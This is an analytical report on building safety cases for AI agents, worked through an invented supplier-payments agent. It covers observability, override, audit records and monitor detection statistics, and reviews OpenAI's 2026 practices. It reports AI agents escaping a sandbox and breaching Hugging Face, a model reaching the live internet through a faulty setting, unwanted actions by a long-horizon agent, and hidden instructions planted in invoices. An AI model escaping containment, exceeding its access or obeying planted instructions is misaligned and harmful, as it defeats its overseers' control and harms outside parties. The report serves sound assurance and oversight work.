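# Observability, Override and Audit Records in Safety Cases for AI Agents

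## Safety cases, AI agents and the three controls

A safety case uses evidence and step-by-step reasoning to argue that people can run a system safely enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and military equipment, often because a regulator or buyer requires one. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been applying the method to AI. It must now also cover AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model and tools to take actions such as sending a message or releasing a payment.

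A safety case for a deployed agent can draw on three controls. Observability lets people see what the agent is doing, override lets them stop it, and an audit record keeps a history of its actions that nobody can change unnoticed. How much each control adds to the case for safety is harder to judge than it seems.

### The parts of a safety case

An invented example helps to tell the parts apart. A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and releases payments through a payment service, which passes them to the bank. Above £10,000, a member of the finance staff must approve the payment first. One small piece of this agent's safety case could run:

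- Claim: the agent cannot release a payment above £10,000 unless a person has approved it.
- Argument: every payment goes through the payment service, and the service refuses any payment above the limit that arrives without a valid approval.
- Evidence: the service refused all 400 unapproved payments that testers sent to it, and a review of the agent's access rights found no other route to the bank.

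A claim is a statement that can be true or false and needs support from evidence or from further claims below it. A real case has many layers of claims, from "the agent is safe enough to run" at the top to claims narrow enough to settle with a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the layers. The context is the set of facts that specify what a claim is about, such as this version of the model, this payment service and this limit. Assumptions are statements the author takes as true without supporting them. One assumption here is that nobody has stolen an approver's login.

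A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. If the agent also has a refund tool, and refunds reach the bank by another path, then the access review missed something and the claim is probably false. A subtler defeater is that the agent could split a £30,000 invoice into four payments of £7,500, none of which needs approval. The claim would still be true and the tests still valid, but they would not support the next claim up, that no large sum leaves the company without a person's consent.

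A common fault in safety cases is leaving out the argument. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost nothing on how the analysis bears on the safety objectives, so the reader has to guess at the reasoning. He observes that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the safety case's author.

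Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram describes the reasoning step, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim down to its support and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. An assumption drawn beside a claim applies to the whole branch beneath it, so the author doesn't have to repeat it, but readers can easily forget it. Version 3 of the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross over anything that a challenge has defeated. The working group warns critics against attacking valid evidence when the weak part is the inference from it, as with the split invoice. It also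 says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

### From reactors to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents did much to spread it further, and Kelly names the Clapham rail crash and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, both in 1988. Both industries already had safety standards, but according to Kelly, the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Until then, regulators had mostly prescribed how to build things, and an operator could claim safety by complying. Under the newer regime, the operator has to argue that the system is safe. By 2003 engineers had used GSN for the avionics of the Eurofighter, the extension of London's Jubilee line and air traffic control in Sweden.

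The defence sector kept the method and made it routine. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, ASEMS, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Work on the case begins at the concept stage and continues while the system is in service. The minimum evidence includes proof that the safety requirements match the system as built and that the people in key roles were competent to fill them. Their competence matters for AI agents because a person who has to approve or stop an action is part of the control.

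AI developers have borrowed safety cases from other fields of engineering, where they are widely used. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but nobody has measured their effect very well, and Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they reduce harm.

The first detailed framework for AI came in March 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out six steps. The developer defines the whole system and the decision at hand, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and then assesses what the parts could do together. They also sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds:

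- Inability: the AI could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.
- Control: it might be able to, but the measures around it prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, and reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

Observability and override belong mainly to the control argument, which deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that some of the models and users pursue their best available plan for causing harm. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) then has to show that such plans fail against the measures in place.

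Later the same year, Buhl and colleagues gave the method a simpler structure, consisting of objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. Both papers deal with catastrophes of that order. The objective for a payments agent would more likely be a limit on money lost. Buhl and colleagues allow that the method can be used for other risks, and its structure does not depend on the scale of the harm.

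The UK's AI Security Institute took up safety cases as a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that this work mostly justifies a finished system instead of shaping its development. In September 2026, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted that they could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Two months later, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced new processes, including safety cases.

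OpenAI's September guidelines contain early versions of all three controls. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines recommend live monitoring, an alert that can automatically pause a run before it leads to harm, and write-once storage for transcripts of what agents did. However, the guidelines apply to one stage of training and don't cover deployment. The payments company could borrow the ideas but would have to make its own argument.

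### What changes when the system acts

A chatbot produces text, and a person usually decides whether to act on it. If the payments company had only a chatbot, it might recommend paying a forged invoice, but a clerk could still look at the invoice and decline. The agent would pay the invoice itself, because its tools carry out the model's decisions, including the mistaken ones. These tools are functions in other software that the model can call. Here they open the mailbox, search the purchase orders and instruct the payment service.

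An agent also works over many steps, each starting from the results of the last. If one step in a thousand goes wrong and the errors are independent, about 5% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one error. Later steps then build on that error. For example, an agent that misreads a bank account number may save the wrong number to the supplier's file, and next month's payment will use it.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Staff can delete a draft, but in practice they cannot recover a transfer once it has reached a fraudster's account and been moved on. Timing therefore matters in a safety case for an agent in a way it seldom does for a chatbot. Even an accurate alarm, if it comes an hour too late, may only help staff stop the next payment.

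The safety case therefore has to cover more than the model. The same model is fairly harmless with read-only access to invoices and quite dangerous with an unlimited line to the bank, so a claim about the model alone does little to show that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues already applied the argument to the whole collection of models, ordinary software and humans that a developer deploys. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, lists more specifically what the top-level claim should identify: the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the domain of operation, who holds authority over what, the capabilities required and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the payments agent, that means naming the model version, each tool, the £10,000 limit, the people who may approve payments, the kinds of supplier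 it may pay and the loss the company is willing to bear. If someone later adds the refund tool, the argument no longer describes the system in use.

### Observability, override and the audit record

Observability is the degree to which people and monitors can tell what the agent is doing, and what state it is in, while it runs. A monitor is a person, rule or model that examines the agent's activity and raises alerts. It can examine only what the system exposes. If the payments agent displays the destination account of every transfer, but no person or rule compares those accounts with the supplier register, the company has observability without monitoring. The company might also have a monitor that reads all the agent's messages but never sees the instructions that go to the payment service. OpenAI uses a related term, monitorability, for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe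 behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

An incident in July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI already knew how the incident had unfolded when it ran this test, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in a future incident.

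Override is the ability of an authorised person or system to refuse, pause, stop or take over the agent's actions. An agent's willingness to stop is a separate property. If a clerk types "stop all payments" and the agent complies, the company has learned only that this agent complied this time. If the clerk instead withdraws the agent's access at the payment service, later payments fail whatever the agent does. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, willingness belongs to a trustworthiness argument and override to a control argument, and they need different evidence. A company that tests its stop procedure only on a compliant agent has not tested whether it works when an agent does not comply, which is the situation the procedure is for.

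The audit record is a lasting account of the agent's actions, the approvals it received and the context in which it acted, kept for later examination. Someone with enough access to the storage can generally alter such records, even though vendors and engineers often call them immutable. In technical use, the term usually means tamper-evident, which is to say that a later examiner can detect any change, typically because each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint that depends on the entries before it. A tamper-evident record can still be inaccurate, because the store preserves whatever the system wrote, including errors such as a wrong payee.

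### Why a control's existence is not enough

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) combines all three controls in one design. A monitor adds each event the agent produces to a running trace and checks the trace against a list of safety properties. If it finds a violation, the system pauses the agent, rolls back its work or escalates the matter, and logs the violation as a new event. If a check is inconclusive, the system increments a counter. The design relies on a store that accepts new entries but no edits and makes tampering evident. The paper concludes from this that the monitor has a "complete, trustworthy record" of the agent's behaviour.

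The design is sensible, but the storage alone cannot guarantee a "complete" record. It protects only the events it receives, and it will miss any action the agent takes through a route that bypasses it, such as the refund tool. The list of safety properties may also omit the one that matters. For example, a rule about single payments above £10,000 would allow all four payments of the split invoice. A pause prevents a loss only if it takes effect before the money leaves, and somebody would have to measure whether it does.

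Suppose the payments company sends a reviewer three genuine documents: a screenshot of the dashboard, the written stop procedure and the settings of the record store. Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must be about outcomes, but these documents describe a product. They don't show whether anyone would notice a changed bank account among several hundred ordinary payments, whether that person could stop the transfer in time, or whether the record would later show who approved what and on which information. A control can work as its designers intended and still give no reason to believe that the system is safe. The reviewer must work out what further evidence would provide that reason.

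## From hazards to the claims each control must support

Safety engineers decide what evidence a control needs by reasoning back from the harm to the control. A company that starts by asking what its dashboard might be good for can easily end up with a list of features.

Suppose the payments company has now decided that the agent will make 10,000 payments a month, in euros, and has lowered the limit for payments without human approval to 5,000 euros each. The payment service holds every payment for 60 minutes, during which staff can cancel it. After that, the payment is irrevocable. The agent could therefore pay out up to 50 million euros a month without anyone's approval. If it works only in office hours, it makes about one payment a minute, so about 60 payments, worth up to 300,000 euros, are on hold at any time.

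### The boundary and the permitted uses

The company first has to decide what belongs to the system. Here it includes the model with its instructions and tools, the payment service, the monitor, the record store and the finance staff who answer alerts. If the company left the staff out, it could not claim in its safety case that anyone would stop a wrong payment. The bank and the suppliers are outside the system, so the company can only make assumptions about them.

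The supplier register, which lists each supplier's bank account, is harder to place. The agent only reads it, and the purchasing department maintains it. If the company leaves the register outside and assumes that nobody has entered a false account number, a fraudster who persuades a purchasing clerk to change a number would defeat much of the case without touching the agent. Writing the assumption down at least lets a reviewer challenge it.

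A boundary this wide means more work, but a narrow one would miss many of the failures that matter. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on testing and assuring agents and similar systems. It argues that agents often fail through interactions among the planner, memory, tools and users, so the evidence has to cover whole runs. For example, an invoice reader and a payment tool could each pass their own tests while the agent sends the wrong field from one to the other. The argument about whole runs is the paper's own synthesis, while its data are counts of how many papers address each topic. It counts 105 that mainly concern behaviour and only 14 that concern whether a system stays valid over time.

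The permitted uses are narrower than what the agent could do. It may pay invoices in euros from suppliers on the register when a purchase order matches, but it may not pay refunds or salaries, or add suppliers. Telling the agent not to pay refunds gives that restriction weak support. Support is stronger if the agent has no refund tool and the payment service would reject any refund request it made.

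### The hazard, the top claim and the tree

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is a payment to the wrong account that is still in the hold. Possible causes include a forged invoice, a misread digit, or a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay someone else. The harm occurs when the hold ends and the money is gone. The harm window is the time between a faulty action and the last moment anyone can prevent its harm, which here is 60 minutes.

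The hazard would remain even if the company blocked every account that is not on the register. Suppliers change banks, so an unregistered account may be correct. The agent may also confuse two suppliers with similar names and choose a registered account that belongs to the wrong one. A person or a system therefore has to judge the doubtful cases.

Other hazards are that the agent pays twice, pays the wrong amount or fails to pay at all. A missed payment may be serious for a small supplier, and it would be more likely if staff used a stop procedure too freely.

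According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers usually identify the hazards, assess and control their risks, and set an acceptable level. Suppose the company's managers accept an average of one irrevocable payment to the wrong account per month. The company needs a claim about how often such payments happen, because no amount of testing could show that they never will, and because an agent can take different courses from the same starting point, as Mirto and colleagues point out.

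The argument can then take this form:

- Top claim: the agent is safe enough to pay registered suppliers within its permitted uses.
  - Wrong account: on average, no more than one payment a month to a wrong account becomes irrevocable.
    - Assumption: nobody has entered a false account number in the supplier register.
    - The agent addresses no more than 10 payments a month to a wrong account.
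    - The company cancels at least 90% of those payments before the 60-minute hold ends.
      - Notice: the monitor flags at least 95% of them within 20 minutes of the agent's instruction.
      - Decide: for at least 97% of the wrong payments it flags, an authorised person orders a cancellation within 30 minutes of the alert.
      - Stop: the payment service carries out at least 99% of those orders within 5 minutes, whatever the agent does.
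      - Hold: the payment service never releases a payment early.
  - Wrong amount or double payment: a separate branch.
  - Payment wrongly withheld: a separate branch.
  - The list of hazards is complete enough for this use.
  - Records, in support of the evidence in every branch: the audit record contains each instruction, alert, decision and cancellation with its time, and an examiner can detect any later change.

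The numbers are invented, but they have to be consistent with each other. The company must cancel nine out of ten wrong payments. The success rates of the three links multiply (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 is about 0.91), so the chain just meets the 90% target. If the company required only 90% from each link, the chain would cancel only 73% of wrong payments, and nearly three a month would get through. The deadlines add up to 55 minutes, five less than the limit. The company can find out only by testing whether the monitor, the staff and the payment service meet these figures.

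The claim about the list of hazards is different, because no test can show that the company has thought of everything. The company can add to the list by asking people who have dealt with payment fraud and by reviewing its own past errors, but it still can't prove that the list is complete.

### Claims that a test could refute

A photograph is enough to prove the claim "a stop button exists". The claim would still be true if the button took an hour to work, failed at weekends, or prevented the agent from starting new payments but let those already in the hold go through to the bank.

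The corresponding claim in the tree is much easier to get wrong. In full, it would be that when an authorised person orders the cancellation of a payment to a wrong account, the payment service cancels it within 5 minutes in at least 99% of cases, at any hour when payments are in the hold and whatever the agent does. This names the hazard, the time limit and the success rate. If testers order 100 cancellations and ten payments still go through, the claim is probably false.

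The same change improves claims about the other controls. "Staff monitor the agent" becomes a detection rate (the share of harmful or faulty actions that the monitor flags) with a deadline. "The logs are immutable" becomes a claim about which events are recorded and whether an examiner would notice an alteration. Mirto and colleagues cite "escalate appropriately" as a goal that is too incomplete and too dependent on context to test as it stands. The payments company would have to specify which payments the agent must refer to a person, and how soon.

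A claim can also be too strong. Feakins and colleagues criticise an argument about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that contains the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The evidence is placed directly beneath the claim, with no reasoning to show why a model's failure on some set of hacking tests would mean there is no risk at all.

Even a clearly stated rate depends on which cases testers chose. If they try all their cancellations on a quiet Tuesday morning, the 99% may not hold when the system is busy.

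### Notice, decide, stop

The monitor might flag a wrong payment within seconds, but the company still loses the money if nobody acts on the alert. It also loses the money if the stop procedure works perfectly but the alert arrives after 61 minutes. Observability and override reduce the risk only when the whole chain, from detecting the payment to stopping it, finishes inside the harm window. The company therefore can't claim a separate risk reduction for each.

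OpenAI has set times for such a chain in its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. An alert that points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

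If each step took its full time, the chain would take 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the money would have left the payments company 35 seconds before it finished. OpenAI's times apply to training and research, where the harm window may be much longer or much shorter, so they aren't wrong for OpenAI, but the payments company could not copy them. A faster stop wouldn't help much either, because noticing and deciding take up almost all of the hour.

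Actual times can be shorter than the limits. In September 2026, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of the July incident because the detection happened live. But it is a single case, and these times run only to the start of the review, not to a decision.

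The payments company could usefully adopt one part of OpenAI's rule, under which teams are supposed to pause if they can't reach a conclusion in time. The payment service could keep a flagged payment on hold until someone clears it. A slow decision would then no longer lose money, and the company could replace the 97% in the tree with a claim about how rarely staff clear a payment they should have cancelled. But if the monitor wrongly flags 2% of payments, suppliers will have to wait for a person to clear about 200 correct payments a month, and the branch on wrongly withheld payments has to account for these delays.

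What the stop acts on also matters. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room gives every research job at OpenAI an identifier. The software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission before producing more output for it. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers' own code is decentralised and changes often. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests.

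CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of the job may keep running after a stop, but without further output from the model. Such a stop would prevent the payments agent from making new payments but would not stop the 60 or so already in the hold, so the company also needs a way to cancel payments at the payment service. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35-second claim is strong in form because it sets a time limit, but so far the only support for it comes from OpenAI.

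### What the audit record contributes

The audit record is outside the wrong-account branch of the tree because it does not affect how many payments go to the wrong account. Even if it captured every instruction, alert and decision, the agent would still address ten payments a month to the wrong account, and staff would cancel as many of them as before.

The audit record makes the evidence in that branch believable. The claim that the monitor flags wrong payments within 20 minutes depends on the recorded times of the agent's instruction and the alert. If the team that runs the monitor can edit both, a reviewer has only the team's word for the result. A missing entry is just as damaging, because a wrong payment that was never recorded will not count as a miss. OpenAI's replay of the July incident also depended on records, since it used the agents' stored activity.

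The record also helps staff correct mistakes. When a supplier complains that it hasn't received its money, staff can look up the account that received it instead, search for other payments to that account, and find the invoice that the agent misread. If any of those other payments are still in the hold, the record can help staff prevent further losses. The Indian Express gives a similar reason for the tamper-proof transcripts in OpenAI's September guidelines, saying they could make investigations of incidents reliable and prevent accidental edits.

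### The York BIG argument

The tree covers one product in one company. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a general structure for such arguments, covering systems from narrow AI to those built on frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical claims, so that a change in one can lead to changes in the others. A grounded case follows long-standing safety practice, for example by deriving requirements from hazards and matching the effort to the risk.

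The plan has four parts:

- The AI ethics argument justifies the trade-offs between safety and other principles to the people they affect.
- The AI system safety argument covers the hazards of the wider system and the evidence that its controls are suitable.
- The purpose-specific model argument deals with a model trained for one task, such as spotting pedestrians, and justifies its training and test data.
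- The general-purpose model argument deals with the capabilities and guardrails of a model that can serve many purposes, using evidence from evaluations, audits and red teaming.

Habli and colleagues put monitoring and human oversight under the system safety argument, so most of the payments tree belongs there. The evidence for the general-purpose model would come mainly from its developer. Habli and colleagues observe that most work on frontier safety cases looks at a model's capabilities apart from any particular deployment. A developer's tests of whether its model helps people build weapons provide little evidence about whether it will misread invoices, so the payments company has to produce that evidence itself.

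A monitor that looks for unfamiliar accounts may delay payments to new and small suppliers more often than to large ones, a problem that the ethics argument covers and the tree would miss. The company could meet its target for limiting wrong payments and treat these suppliers unfairly in doing so. Under the BIG argument, it would have to justify that treatment to the suppliers or their representatives.

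Habli and colleagues illustrate integration with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. One clinical risk is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high. The claim that the system avoids this is linked to a technical claim that training penalised the model for such recommendations. The payments company has to track similar links. If the finance team loses a member and now needs 45 minutes to decide instead of 30, the monitor has to raise its alert within 10 minutes instead of 20.

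The plan helps an author see where a claim belongs and which other claims it relates to, but it could also be filled in mechanically. Habli and colleagues recall that the review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to the danger of a safety case becoming a paper exercise.

### Do frontier safety cases neglect established practice?

Feakins and colleagues (Habli is an author of both papers) think that much of the work on frontier AI is heading towards that kind of exercise. AI researchers justify their use of safety cases by pointing to nuclear power, aviation and other industries that rely on them. This reasoning holds only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use, and Feakins and colleagues argue that many of those techniques are missing from the AI work.

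Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases mostly depend on whether anyone can find a problem with a finished model. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development. Engineers do fire birds at engines, but that test is only one step in the safety argument.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence had already examined and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a later paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems of low capability. They think that the more a system can do, the more likely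 it is to need a safe organisation around it.

Defenders can reply that the charge is partly unfair. Buhl and colleagues ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count design, training and safeguards as development. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment but say their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but find the discussion too thin. They also consider the frontier work's evaluation methods rigorous and want to keep them.

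A stronger reply is that AI developers can't predict how a model will behave as well as an engine designer can calculate how a blade will behave from its shape. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so the safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model, however carefully they worked beforehand. And since nobody has good evidence on how well safety cases work in other industries, departing from those industries' practice is not necessarily a loss.

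Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, argues that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development. If so, they and Greenblatt object to much the same thing, a document written at the end to confirm a decision.

The payments agent gives each side some support. Its 60-minute hold is a design decision. If the company had built the agent on instant payments and written the safety case just before launch, it would have found that no person could finish the chain in time. It could then have redesigned the product or, more temptingly, softened the claim. Feakins and colleagues worry about this, and they seem to me to be right about timing.

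However, the company did not train the model and can't inspect how its developer trained it. For the model, it has to rely on tests and outside controls, as the defenders would expect.

### How OpenAI has used safety cases

Since Feakins and colleagues published their criticism in March 2026, OpenAI has given more attention to the stage they found neglected. On 28 September, it proposed that developers have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

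In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi outlines the operational part. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run. Staff record dissenting views and imagine in advance how the run might fail. The developer must also be able to pause and roll back, and must give an account of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.

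Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and the payments tree has the same weakness because it claims that its list of hazards is complete enough. Thezvi would like OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The payments company would then have to record every wrong payment that staff cancelled in time, which it needs to do anyway to know how many the agent makes.

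Raj reports that, by November, OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it also distinguishes research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

How much OpenAI relies on each protection changes between training and deployment. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as intended), so it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes. In deployment, the model needs wider access to be useful, so the safety argument has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls.

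These processes have caused, or at least coincided with, some practical changes. OpenAI says its requirements slow model releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, says training and evaluation were halted for 11 days after the September escape. The halt followed an incident, so it doesn't show that a safety case would have stopped a run beforehand.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is independent of OpenAI the way a nuclear regulator is independent of a plant's operator. To judge an approved safety case, an outside reviewer would need to see its claims, including their hazards, time limits and success rates, and the evidence for each claim.

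## Observability and the evidence that trouble is noticed

In the payments company's safety case, observability supports only the claim that the monitor flags at least 95% of payments to a wrong account within 20 minutes of the agent's instruction. The company has to show that the monitor receives data about every payment, and measure how often and how quickly it raises an alert when a payment goes to a wrong account. This is hard to measure because the monitor's worst failures produce no alerts to count.

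### What the company can record

To instrument an agent is to add software that records its activity as it works. The usual record is a trace, which covers one run of the agent from start to finish, such as the handling of one invoice. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers a single operation and includes its start and end times, its result and a reference to the operation that set it off. The trace of an ordinary payment might contain these spans:

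- 09:14:02: a tool call opens invoice 4471 in the mailbox.
- 09:14:05: a model call takes the invoice and the agent's instructions as input and returns the supplier's name, the amount and an account number.
- 09:14:09: a tool call searches the purchase orders and finds one match.
- 09:14:13: a tool call instructs the payment service to send 3,200 euros to an account ending in 0718, and the 60-minute hold begins.

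Suppose the account number on the invoice ends in 0178. A monitor could find the error by comparing the last span with the invoice, but staff need the model's input and output to find the cause. If the digits are right in the input but wrong in the output, the model swapped them. If the input is already wrong, the error came from the software that turns invoices into text, and a better model wouldn't fix it.

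A monitor that checks spans one at a time will miss faults that are visible only across the sequence. For instance, when the agent splits a large invoice into several payments, each instruction is within the limit, so the monitor has to add up payments by invoice and by supplier, sometimes across several traces.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work unsupervised for very long periods took kinds of unwanted actions during limited internal use that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the agent's full sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one by one can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

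### Why outside signals count for more than the agent's account

An agent may write in its final summary that it paid invoice 4471 to the correct account. This is weak evidence even if the agent never deceives anyone. If it swapped two digits of the account number earlier in the task, it will still be working from the wrong number and will report success just as it would after a correct payment.

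Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, 10 of them to the wrong account, and reports success for all the correct payments and 95% of the wrong ones. Among the payments reported as successful, about 9.5 in 10,000 are wrong, compared with 10 in 10,000 overall. A separate program then compares each account with the supplier register and finds a match for 98% of the correct payments and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the payments that match, only about 1 in 10,000 is wrong. The comparison is stronger evidence because its result depends heavily on whether the payment is right, while the agent's report is nearly the same either way.

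The company can draw on several signals, and their weaknesses differ:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | Errors in the work usually carry over into the summary |
| Model inputs and outputs | Where a wrong number came from | They don't show what other software then did |
| Tool calls | Which instructions the agent issued | They cover only the tools that the company instrumented |
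| Network and payment service logs | What left the company's systems, including by unexpected routes | Staff may struggle to match an entry to an invoice |
| Bank statements and supplier complaints | Where the money went, or failed to go | They usually arrive after the hold has ended |

People's reactions are an outside signal too. OpenAI has used models to read conversations for signs that something went wrong, including signs that users gave unknowingly. For the payments agent, the nearest equivalent is a supplier's letter asking why an invoice is still unpaid. By then it is too late to save the money, but the company learns of a payment that the monitor missed.

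An outside signal helps detect a fault only to the extent that it is independent of that fault. If a fraudster has had a false account number entered in the register, every payment to that account will match the register. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may misread the same blurred digit.

### The share of activity the monitor covers

Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that reaches the monitor. To measure it, the company needs an outside count, which the bank can supply, because the monitor's own records leave out whatever the monitor never received. If the bank processed 10,000 payments from the agent in a month and the company has traces for 9,940 of them, 60 payments went unobserved and coverage was 99.4%. A monitor that catches 95% of the faults it could see would then catch about 94.4% of all faults, provided the unobserved payments are no more likely to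 be faulty than the others.

Payments that escape monitoring may well be worse than monitored ones, because they tend to escape when something about them is unusual, such as a new tool or a test version of the agent that someone connected to the live bank account. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI was using in March across its standard internal deployments. Blockchain News, a secondary source, reports that the system covers over 99.9% of traffic and that the rest comes from bespoke or local setups. People build bespoke setups for work that the standard one doesn't suit, so the remaining traffic may contain more than its share of the risk.

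A few months later, OpenAI had a serious incident in a setting this percentage did not cover. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the July breach of Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

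OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had an adequate detector but wasn't running it where it was needed. A reviewer should ask for monitoring coverage by type of activity, because a single average, dominated by ordinary coding work, would have hidden the gap in evaluations.

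### How many faults the monitor catches

To measure the detection rate, the company needs cases it already knows are faulty. Testers can create them with seeded faults, which are faulty actions inserted on purpose to test whether the controls respond. For example, they might give the agent an invoice with an altered account number and set the payment service to block the transfer whatever the monitor does.

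If the monitor flags every seeded fault, its miss rate could still be above zero. Let m be the true miss rate, and assume that the monitor's results on different faults are independent. The chance that it catches all n faults is (1 − m) to the power n. Statisticians look for the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%, which is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on a monitor's miss rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of detecting every fault in the test. If the monitor misses none, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults tested, or about 1% for 300 faults. To show a miss rate below 5%, a company would need to test 59 faults without a miss.

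The payments monitor does less well and flags 285 of 300 seeded faults within 20 minutes, an observed miss rate of 5%. For the upper bound, the company finds the miss rate at which the chance of 15 or fewer misses in 300 falls to 5%. That rate is about 7.6%, so the test supports a detection rate of at least 92.4%. This is below the 95% claimed in the tree, even though the monitor detected 95% of the faults in the test.

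With 92.4% instead of 95%, the chain from alert to cancellation would stop about 89% of wrong payments, just below the 90% target. At ten wrong payments a month, an average of about 1.1 would get through instead of 0.9. The managers may accept this, but then they should change the claim. To keep it, they could improve the monitor and test it again on new faults. To demonstrate 95% in a test of 300 faults, the monitor could miss no more than eight, which means it would have to catch about 97% of them.

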